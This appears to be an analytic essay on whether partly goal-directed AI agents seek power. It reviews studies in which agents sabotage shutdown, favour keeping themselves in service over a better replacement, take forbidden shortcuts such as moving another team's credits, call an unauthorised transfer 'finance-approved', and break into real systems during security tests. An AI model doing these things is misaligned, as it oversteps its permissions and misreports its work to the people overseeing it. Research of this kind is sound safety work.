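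This objection matters a great deal for power-seeking, because an agent that makes inconsistent errors may still have a goal. Suppose that operators want the machine with the off switch to shut down, and on each attempt it picks one of the other nine outcomes at random. Variance makes up 44% of the error if we calculate it from squared differences across all ten outcomes, but none of the error if we record only whether the machine is on or off, because the machine avoids shutdown every time.

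As with goal drift, an agent whose goal varied from one attempt to the next could still seek power fairly consistently, but changing goals would limit what it could achieve over time. If the machine had a new random goal each evening, its chance of still running after 20 evenings would fall from 0.90 to about 0.12. Resources gathered for one goal might still be useful for the next, but a specialised plan probably wouldn't be.

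Error-incoherence also doesn't distinguish habits from goals. An agent could have low error-incoherence because it steadily pursues a wrong goal, or because it has a rigid habit and no goal that matters at that moment. For example, a rat that always presses the lever for food it no longer wants makes a perfectly consistent mistake. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the 2023 essay that inspired the paper, points out that this way of thinking about coherence counts simple stimulus-response behaviour as highly coherent. The essay itself places a thermostat among the most coherent systems.

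*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure of inconsistency combines at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and need different fixes. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion, and focuses on the comparison between questions grouped by reasoning length. The comparison of attempts at the same question partly answers this criticism, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer because it has already become confused.

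A commenter on RobertM's post asks how agents could be growing less coherent while developers compete to have them complete ever longer tasks. The two trends are compatible because error-incoherence is the share of a model's errors that are inconsistent, which can rise even as the model makes far fewer errors. But the trends also suggest that this share is a poor guide to whether an agent can carry out a long plan, and that the agent's total rate of serious errors matters more. Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, so their figures don't cover the models of late 2026.

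### Pressure and goal drift

Two studies have measured goal drift in language-model agents. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They prompted the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and the available stocks made these goals conflict. Emails and news articles then pushed the agent towards the other goal without directly telling it to change.

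The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling an agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore everything else greatly reduced the drift.

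In a second experiment, the agent first had to make money as a step towards reducing emissions later. When the fund reached a set size, the agent was supposed to sell its high-emission stocks and invest in cleaner ones. Most of the models drifted more the longer they had spent making money. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose new investments that fit the emissions goal, even after 64 rounds, and only occasionally failed to sell some old stocks. The models were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

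This is closer to the consultant's case than the key experiment is, since the agents pursued money as a means and some kept favouring it after it had served its purpose. Arike and colleagues tested why the agents drifted. Filling the transcript with an equal length of meaningless text caused much less drift, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main reason. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with nonsense, the agents became more likely to drift as the number of nonsense responses grew. The researchers suggest that agents copy patterns from their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations they checked weren't statistically significant. If they are right, this drift resembles a value-free habit, which repetition alone strengthens, but here the repetition happens within a single transcript and doesn't change the model's weights.

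*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading study with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The newer models barely drifted over 30 rounds under the original kind of pressure.

The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini partway through a run in which the older model had already drifted from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In another experiment, the new model took over after the previous agent had spent a long period pursuing a temporary goal of reducing emissions, and the final goal was profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Many of the other models put new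 money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they had inherited. They seemed to know the final goal, so they had probably not adopted the old one.

A model's own past behaviour can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 rounds and then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. This fits the idea that planning can override a repeated pattern, although reasoning didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every experiment.

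How much drift the models inherited also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, they were assigned to put insured patients first but pressured to treat the sickest first, so drift from an assigned goal need not be harmful. Most of the newer models returned fully to the assigned goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio and leaves less doubt about what the goal requires. An agent that takes over a complicated project may therefore be more likely to continue what its predecessor was doing, whether that was accumulating resources or leaving them alone.

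## Whether language-model agents pursue power and self-preservation

The agents in the drift experiments often kept accumulating assets, but only because an instruction or an earlier agent had started them doing so. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent with an ordinary task should sometimes gain resources or avoid shutdown even when nobody has asked it to. Several studies have given language models the chance to do this, and some did, though researchers disagree about why.

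### Four explanations for resisting shutdown

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that models working on simple maths tasks often sabotaged their own shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that conflicting instructions could explain this. If a model has problems left to solve when a shutdown is due, it has to guess whether its operators care more about the problems or the shutdown. It may block the shutdown because it believes they want the problems solved.

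Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) accept in *Instrumental Choices* that ambiguity and sensitivity to the prompt's wording can explain much of the resistance. But such behaviour has at least four possible explanations, and each suggests a different way to stop it.

| Explanation | Why the agent avoids shutdown | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Means to a goal | It has worked out that staying on serves its goal | Making staying on useless for that goal |
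| Following instructions | It thinks its operators want the task finished above all | Telling it clearly that shutdown comes first |
| Imitation | Its training text includes stories about machines that resist shutdown | Removing whatever makes the situation resemble such a story |
| Trained tendency | Training rewarded similar actions, and it repeats them without a plan | Further training, since explaining the situation may not help |

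These explanations can overlap. An agent may misread its instructions, conclude that finishing the task matters most, and then work out that it has to keep running to finish. But only an agent that treats survival as a means to an end behaves as the thesis of instrumental convergence describes. An agent that plans less often should treat survival this way less often, but that is no reason to expect it to imitate less or to lose tendencies that never depended on planning.

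### Shortcuts that help to finish a task

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks. Each task had an official way to finish and a shortcut. In one task, a team was running out of credits for its cloud services. The agent could scale the services down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included using an account with higher privileges, interfering with controls that were about to shut something down, and leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

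The prompts never mentioned the shortcut, so the agent had to discover it in the files and tools. A program then checked the system's state to see whether the agent had used it. The scoring therefore didn't depend on the agent's account of its own reasons.

Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%.

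| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success described as critical, with existential language | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
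| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions that permitted the shortcut. Much as in outcome devaluation, the action stayed available and only its usefulness changed. The agents took the shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it was useless. An agent that acted from habit, or that liked acquiring things, should have kept taking it even when it was useless. These numbers are small, but they are good evidence that the agents usually took the shortcut to help finish the task.

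The difference, 7.6 percentage points, is also an estimate of instrumental pressure at a single decision.

Blocking the official route raised the rate of taking the shortcut more than ninefold, while telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. The agent had reason to want the task done in both cases, but it needed the shortcut only when the official route was blocked. Even then, most agents left the task unfinished. In one pair of runs, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 had both tried the official steps and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took the 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

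GLM-5.1 took exactly what the task required. An agent that wanted resources for later use would have had a reason to take more. Most of the benchmark's shortcuts are similarly limited, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that some may not strictly fall under the instrumental convergence thesis. They found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

In 18 of the 86 cases, the policy permitted the shortcut, so the agent broke no rule. Three AI models, one of which was also among the ten tested, reviewed the records and confirmed 83 of the cases as shortcuts aimed at finishing the task. In two of the remaining three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had declined to interfere with the shutdown controls, and the detector had probably misread a harmless command. In 74 of the 83 confirmed cases, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting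 out the limits. Some agents then misdescribed what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash called one unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they account for 57 of the 86 times this happened. The other eight models averaged 2.2%, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it. Ability doesn't explain the gap, because the ten models together completed 98.9% of the tasks when the official route was open.

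Low rates still matter if agents do many tasks. If a company divided 100 baseline tasks at random among these ten models, a rate of 1.9% would mean about an 85% chance that at least one agent took a forbidden shortcut, assuming the runs were independent. However, four cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

The results support part of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's reply. Making the policy vague more than tripled the rate of shortcuts. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, agents with no official way to finish took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Any one of three changes cut this to four: a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, a prompt that stated the specific limit, or an approved way to report being stuck. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from seven cases in nine runs to none, and Gemini 3 Flash went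 from six to four.

But ambiguity can't explain every shortcut, because agents also took some that the policy clearly forbade. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged that transfers were outside the standard workflow and then made one. It seems to have understood the rule but given the task more weight.

The agents may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Reviewers found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and ten of those 11 had no shortcut, but a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. The tasks were also short and had no lasting consequences, so the results are weak evidence of whether an agent would build up power over months.

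### Judging one's own replacement

Only some of those tasks involved a threat of shutdown. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests for self-preservation directly, but doesn't ask models whether they want to survive, because safety training can teach them to deny it. It uses 1,000 generated scenarios in which somebody must decide whether to replace a deployed AI system with a candidate that scores up to five percentage points better on standard tests.

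Each model judged every scenario twice with the same test scores, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the deployed system when it played that system, but recommended replacing it when it played the candidate. The trouble of switching might outweigh a gain of 1.5 points, but it is the same in both roles, so it doesn't justify different recommendations.

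Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. The highest was 77.7%, for a version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before answering, and the lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the deployed role, biased models brought up integration risks and switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but as candidates they dismissed the same costs.

This inconsistency is real, but it doesn't follow from the argument for instrumental convergence. If the deployed system's goal is to serve its operators, a better system would serve that goal better, so it should recommend its own replacement. A hidden goal could explain the bias, but a simpler explanation is that the model argues for whichever side the prompt assigns it, as a person would in a debating competition.

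The results of changing the prompt fit that explanation fairly well. The table shows the rates for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that answers directly and one that reasons before answering.

| Addition to the prompt | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
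| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's utility above your personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The drop for a fine-tuned successor is compatible with instrumental reasoning, because such a successor would probably keep many of the old system's goals. We would also expect the drop if the model were imitating a person who is happier to hand a job over to family than to a stranger. The version without reasoning still favoured itself in 32.1% of scenarios after being instructed to accept replacement, which is harder to attribute to ambiguous instructions.

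Reasoning reduced the bias in other models too. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 54.8% with a medium amount and 37.9% with a lot. Turning off Qwen3-8B's reasoning raised its rate from 41.6% to 85.6%. Of the four explanations, this pattern fits imitation and trained tendencies best. The bias looks like a default response that reasoning partly overrides, rather than a conclusion the model reaches by planning. But some of the reduction may come from models recognising that they are being tested. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated cut its rate by 13.5 points, while the version that answers directly didn't improve.

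It is also unclear how much of the bias is towards avoiding replacement. Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral role, in which the model judged two systems unrelated to it. They report that the model's choices as the candidate usually matched its neutral ones, so most of the inconsistency came from the model resisting replacement when it was the deployed system. But when the gap in scores was small, gpt-oss-20b mostly favoured the deployed system in the neutral role. In those scenarios, its choices as the candidate differed from its neutral ones, so its bias was towards being installed. Roughly half of all the scenarios had a gap of less than two points.

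A low rate does not necessarily mean that a model has good judgement either. In a further test with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with lower scores. It may have been consistent because it deferred to whichever model was proposed as its replacement. The models in all of these scenarios could also only make recommendations, and had no way to act to stay in use.

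### Instrumental answers during reinforcement learning

If these tendencies come from training, they should change as training proceeds. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tracked one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, across 16 copies saved at successive points in its training.

The model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour preferred answers over rejected ones (preference optimisation). The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding. Only this stage rewards the model for reaching an objective, so a simple version of the convergence argument implies that instrumental behaviour should grow there.

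Each copy answered 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark about behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-replicating and deceiving supervisors. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning.

| Stage of training | Instrumental answers |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference optimisation | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% |
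| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate of instrumental answers rose to a peak at step 200, then fell to less than half its starting value. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and three started to. The p-values for the fall vary slightly within the paper, but all are below 0.05. The rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, in a larger model from the same family with 32 billion parameters. Alparslan and colleagues tested only the two endpoints for that model, so their results don't show whether its rate rose first.

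The fall is better established than the rise during reinforcement learning. Most of the increase had already happened by the end of preference optimisation, and between steps 50 and 175 the rate stayed between 34% and 41%. The peak, at step 200, is only six prompts above the level after preference optimisation. The judging is also least reliable there. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 55.3% of the answers at that step, compared with 88.2% for the final model.

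Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct maths and code give a model little reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone, and that this training may narrow the range of its responses. The result may also have a more mundane cause, because they cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Reinforcement learning often makes a model reason at greater length, so the later copies of the model may have run out of space before they reached the part of the answer that would have counted.

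The study scored what the model wrote, so it can't show what the model would do with real tools. Some of the prompts also encourage bad behaviour. One includes an instruction to add steps that people might not immediately notice. The fall could therefore mean that the model became worse at playing along with such prompts, or better at declining to. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that more training towards an objective always brings more instrumental behaviour. It doesn't show what would happen if the rewarded tasks required money, access or time.

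### Intrusions during security tests

In the summer of 2026, agents caused harm outside the laboratory. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The prompts described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

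The models gained access to systems that didn't belong to them, which is a form of power. But the tests involved instructions to break into systems, and nothing in the assessment suggests that the models sought the access for a purpose of their own. Following instructions explains most of what happened. The models' remaining fault was giving too little weight to signs that the instructions no longer applied. Partial goal-directedness would not clearly have helped. A model that dropped the task at random would have done less damage, but so would one that pursued it just as steadily and took more care not to harm others.

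Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a more alarming account of separate events at OpenAI, in which groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, and investigated their own mortality. If accurate, this is closer to what Omohundro predicted, because resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. But the piece is a short recap marking the anniversary of a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. The agents' interest in mortality could come from planning, or from the many stories in which machines discover that they can die.

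### A possible case of goal preservation

Omohundro also predicted that agents would protect their goals from change. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, describes a possible case in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

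This is harder to explain as a habit than grabbing a useless key, because the model has to connect its current action with the values of a future model. It could still be imitation, since people have written a lot about AI systems that behave strategically during training. The model also attributed the goals it seemed to protect to its developers, so it may have thought it was doing what they wanted.

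GLM-5.3 reasons this way only occasionally, but that is limited reassurance. Training combines the results of a very large number of attempts, so a few strategic ones might have almost no effect. But if training happened to reward those attempts, the model would reason this way more often afterwards, and this could become a stable tendency.

### Seeking power without a good reason

Instrumental arguments usually assume that an agent seeks power because it expects to benefit. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that a model could be dangerous well before it can judge whether a bid for power makes sense. He thinks a model could acquire a tendency to seek power, regardless of what the power is for, from reinforcement learning or from persona selection, the process by which training settles on one of the many characters a model could play.

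He combines this with the uneven abilities of current systems. A model may be excellent at narrow tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a successful hack advances a larger plan. It could competently carry out each dangerous step of a scheme that has no realistic chance of working, and still harm the people whose systems it broke into along the way.

Taylor concludes that one period of risk begins before the risk from rational power-seeking. The AI model he describes would seek power even without the favourable incentives on Carlsmith's list, so showing it that it would lose might not deter it. He therefore recommends more attention to option control, which means limiting what a system can do instead of relying on its motivations.

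Taylor's argument is plausible, although he supports it with imagined scenarios rather than experiments. The Claude incidents fit only part of his description. They involved skilled intrusion and poor judgement about the wider situation, but no tendency to seek power for its own sake. *Instrumental Choices* is also evidence against a strong tendency of this sort in today's models, since its agents almost never took a shortcut that was permitted but useless.

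In *Intrinsic power-seeking*, Turner suggests that trained agents might come to prefer power for its own sake, in addition to any instrumental reasons they have for wanting it. A commenter objects that this still sounds instrumental. In their view, gaining power is such a common way to succeed that the agent becomes biased towards it and takes too much of it, even when the best strategy requires none.

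The two descriptions differ less than they seem to. In both, power was useful during training, and the agent now pursues it without checking whether it still is. The consultant who can't turn down contracts has the same problem. Being only partly goal-directed does little to keep such an agent from seeking power, because it lacks the planning that would have led it to stop.

### Instrumental convergence as a predictor

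Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and recommends replacing the concept with a framework better grounded in evidence. Arepo argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may not make any meaningful predictions, and that even under the most charitable interpretation it predicts the behaviour of AI systems worse than a good general model should. One of the misuses Arepo cites is the way commentators explained that summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Arepo admits to not being an expert and to generalising from a limited reading of the field.

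The complaint about definitions has some merit. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues count shortcuts, whether or not the policy allowed them, Alparslan and colleagues count suspicious answers, and Migliarini and colleagues count inconsistent recommendations. All three groups connect their results to instrumental convergence. A model such as GPT-5.2 or Claude could easily score high on one measure and low on another, so no single number for "instrumental behaviour" would describe it.

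Instrumental convergence implies that agents should take a shortcut more often when it serves their goal, and *Instrumental Choices* found a large difference in that direction. This confirms that agents use means to reach their ends, which almost nobody doubted, but the distinctive claim is that agents with very different ends will seek the same means. To test it, researchers would have to give the same model many unrelated goals in the same environment and see whether it kept seeking the same resources. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that evidence from single tasks doesn't establish convergence across final goals.

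### Measuring both in the same models

If partial goal-directedness weakens the pressure to seek power, models that pursue their goals less fully should seek power less. None of the studies by Wiedermann-Möller, Alparslan or Migliarini and their colleagues includes a separate measure of goal-directedness, so they can't test this prediction.

A few models have been tested for both goal adherence and self-preservation. GPT-5.1 held to its assigned goal better than the other models that Menon and colleagues tested, and a chat version of it had a self-preservation rate of 20.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which held to its goal less reliably, had a rate of 3.5%. That rate may reflect deference, and two models are too few to show that steadier agents protect themselves more. Experiments with reasoning suggest the opposite, since reasoning helped some models return to their assigned goals, and it reduced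 self-preservation bias.

A proper comparison would use one model at several levels of reasoning, or several saved copies from its training, so that other differences between models didn't affect the result. Researchers would first measure how fully each version uses its abilities to pursue an assigned goal, as Everitt and colleagues did. They would then give each version pairs of tasks that differ only in whether gaining resources or avoiding shutdown would help it achieve the goal. How often a version does these things when they don't help would give a baseline that doesn't depend on the goal, and any increase above that baseline when they do help would be due to the goal.

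The goals should vary too, and the model should be able to achieve at least one of them better by shutting down. If it still resists shutdown when given that goal, it isn't treating survival as a means to that goal.

Obedience would need to be measured separately from goal-directedness. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, so a study that measured only shortcut-taking might wrongly classify them as weakly goal-directed, when they may pursue goals very well but respect the rules. Tasks in which the shortcut is permitted, harmless and clearly the best way to finish would help to distinguish obedience from weak goal-directedness.

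If partial goal-directedness weakens the pressure towards power-seeking, the gap between how often a model seeks useful power and how often it seeks useless power should shrink as goal-directedness falls. The gap might shrink only because the model seeks useful power less often, with no change in how often it seeks useless power.

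## Whether an agent stays only partly goal-directed

Habit and noise can keep an agent from seeking power only while they last. The agent might remove them because they interfere with its goals, or lose resources through inconsistent choices until it changes. Developers and customers also have reason to prefer agents that finish long tasks without getting distracted.

### Agents that repair themselves

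Omohundro expects self-improving systems to make their goals explicit and then align their behaviour with them. In his AGI-08 talk, he imagines that the owners of a chess program also want it to play checkers. The program then has to decide which game to play and how to weigh one against the other. It can do this with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, treats any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement, so systems "will work to become increasingly rational".

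Suppose the machine with the off switch accepts shutdown from habit, although its goal ranks another outcome first. Whenever it plans, it can see that the habit works against its goal. If it can permanently delete the habit in one step, it needs to plan only once. In the worked model, a machine that acts on its goal one time in five has a 0.99 probability of taking such a step within 20 opportunities. Being only partly goal-directed would therefore do little to delay the deletion.

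Many habits take repeated effort to break. Someone who quits smoking has to keep refusing cigarettes for months, and a single lapse can undo the work. A language-model agent usually can't edit its own weights. It can write itself a checklist, but this helps only if the agent reads the checklist when it's relevant.

The agent also has to see the habit as a fault. *AI prediction case study 5 Omohundro's AI drives* points out that some people don't want to improve themselves. It counts this as evidence against Omohundro, or at least as a sign that his idea of improvement is too narrow.

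Self-repair can also make an agent less likely to seek power. An agent that removed its habit of always avoiding shutdown would accept shutdown whenever being off served its goal better.

### Money pumps

The usual argument that inconsistency is costly assumes that somebody exploits it. Suppose an agent has 100 credits and rents a server in Madrid. For the server's location, it prefers Paris to London, London to Madrid, and Madrid to Paris, and it will pay 1 credit for any move it prefers. A trader sells it a move to London, then to Paris, then back to Madrid, which leaves it with the same location and 97 credits. After 33 such rounds, it has 1 credit left.

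This is a money pump. An agent that valued Paris at 3, London at 2 and Madrid at 1 would pay for at most two moves and then stay in Paris.

A partly goal-directed agent may have consistent preferences and still lose money. Suppose an agent always prefers Paris to Madrid, but a trader offers it a free move to Madrid every day, and one time in five it accepts out of habit. Each time it accepts, it notices the mistake and pays 1 credit to return. Over 100 days it loses 20 credits on average, so it would gain by removing the habit if doing so cost less than 20 credits. This limit resembles the cost threshold for acquiring power in the worked model. If no trader ever turns up, the habit costs nothing and the agent has no such reason to remove it.

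An apparent loss may also be something the agent wanted to pay for. Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger. The passenger has ended up back at home with less money, but isn't worried, because they wanted the trip they paid for.

### Grace and Shah on the push towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses this kind of freedom to argue that coherence alone shows very little. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises one that ranks the history with exactly those twitches highest. Twitching isn't goal-directed in the ordinary sense, so we can't conclude that a system is goal-directed just because it maximises a utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply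 goal directed behavior* accepts that the argument is technically sound but says it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Shah later agreed that saying a system maximises utility has real content if we specify what the system would do in every situation, including ones that never arise.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She argues that an agent that already cares about some outcomes has a reason to become more consistent, because it loses things it values when it is inconsistent. The summary *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that there is some pressure in this direction, given a minimal amount of initial goal-directedness, but does not conclude that advanced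 AI has to be coherent.

Shah largely accepted this. He thinks the earlier inference, from being intelligent to having goals at all, is weaker because it doesn't follow from mathematics or logic. He and Grace also agreed that nobody knew how strong the push was for a partly goal-directed agent. It might become substantial as soon as an agent is slightly goal-directed, or stay weak until the agent is almost fully so.

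The worked model suggests that either could be true, depending on how much the agent loses from a lapse. The table shows what an agent with a 20-step plan gains by following it a little more often.

| Share of steps on which it follows the plan | Chance of success if any lapse ends the plan | Average length if a lapse wastes one turn |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.2 to 0.3 | From 1 in 95 trillion to 1 in 29 billion | From 100 to 67 turns |
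| From 0.5 to 0.6 | From 1 in a million to 1 in 27,000 | From 40 to 33 turns |
| From 0.9 to 1 | From 0.12 to 1 | From 22 to 20 turns |

If a single lapse ruins the plan, as it would for an agent that could succeed only through a long, unbroken deception, an erratic agent gains almost nothing from becoming slightly less erratic. Its incentive to improve becomes strong only near full consistency. An agent that gathers resources gradually would have that incentive earlier if lapses merely waste time, because the first improvements would save the most time.

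Shah is also less worried about coherence than about a system that considers many plans, predicts their consequences, scores them by a badly chosen measure and carries out the highest-scoring one. Such a system will consider plans that disempower people, and will score them highly if they improve the measure. A system that predicted the consequences of plans and explained them to people could be very useful without choosing actions this way.

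In a later discussion, someone suggested that a question-answering AI would start using any extra memory its owners connected to it. Shah predicted that a language model of the time would do nothing particularly useful with the memory unless trained to, but he allowed that a sufficiently intelligent system might, depending on how it worked.

### Whether consistency means maximising expected utility

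An agent under pressure to avoid losses still might not become an expected utility maximiser like the agents in Tarsney's and Gallow's arguments. *AI prediction case study 5* accepts that agents who don't maximise expected utility can be exploited, but denies that this directly gives them a drive to become maximisers.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first part too. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that no theorem shows that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a course of action that is worse by its own standards than another it could have taken. The most often cited theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it maximises expected utility. It doesn't show what happens to an agent whose preferences don't meet them.

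One of those conditions is completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose a robot prefers a large battery to a small one but has no settled preference between either battery and a faster processor. It might swap the large battery for the processor and then the processor for the small battery, and end up worse off. Thornley answers that the robot can avoid this loss by never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It gave up the large battery, so it refuses the small one, and it still has no settled preference between either battery and the processor.

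According to the argument from exploitation, advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, because it will avoid exploitation and an agent has to act that way to avoid it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales concludes that this argument fails, though he thinks the way it fails teaches us something about how to model such systems.

These criticisms weaken the case for expecting a perfect maximiser, but they do less to show that habit and noise will persist in an agent's behaviour. Thornley's robot has gaps in its preferences, but it follows its rule without fail, which takes considerable self-control. An agent that sometimes forgot the rule would still lose the battery. Incomplete preferences might make power-seeking harder to predict, since the agent may have no preference between gaining power and leaving things alone, but it could still act reliably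 on the preferences it has.

### Reasons to keep habits

Planning takes time and computation, so an agent can have good reason to act without it. Suppose thinking a decision through costs 0.05 credits, and the habitual response would lose 1 credit in one decision out of 100. Habit then costs an average of 0.01 credits per decision, a fifth of the cost of planning, so the agent does better by keeping the habit.

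The result reverses if habit would lose 1,000 credits on one decision in 1,000. Habit then loses an average of 1 credit per decision, so the agent does better by planning every time. It does better still if it can recognise the risky decisions with little computation and plan only for those. Saving computation is therefore a good reason to expect habits to survive in routine work, but not where a lot of power is at stake.

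An agent may also keep a habit because it approves of it. Someone who repays small debts without thinking might, on reflection, be glad of the habit, because people who decide each time whether to repay are harder to trust. Similarly, an agent that valued its operators' trust might keep a habit of accepting shutdown. But whether it approves depends on its goals. An agent that wanted above all to stay on would keep the habit only if dropping it were difficult or risky, for instance because the operators would notice. So approval is least reliable in the agents whose habits of compliance matter most for safety.

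Evolution provides the best evidence that capable agents can do without a single utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes animals as using many partly independent "vicarious selectors", mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Pain makes it pull back from a thorn, and a more advanced animal can foresee the pain and avoid the bush. These selectors work on different parts of a problem and over different timescales, and according to the paper they never add up to one number.

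It also argues that no system could compute a realistic utility function, because the number of possible outcomes grows too fast as more things interact, and concludes that this rules out instrumental convergence. That conclusion goes too far, because an agent needs only a rough estimate to decide to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A person can't calculate the value of every possible future either, but can still see that having money would help in most of them.

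The animals discussed in the paper are also evidence against this conclusion. They have no single utility function, yet they find food, defend themselves and compete for resources and rank. The paper attributes this to natural selection, which favoured animals that survived and reproduced. It argues that language models face no comparable pressure because users select them for usefulness, which makes them submissive. If so, the protection against power-seeking comes from what people select for, and it would disappear if they began to reward agents for looking after themselves.

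### Selection for finishing long tasks

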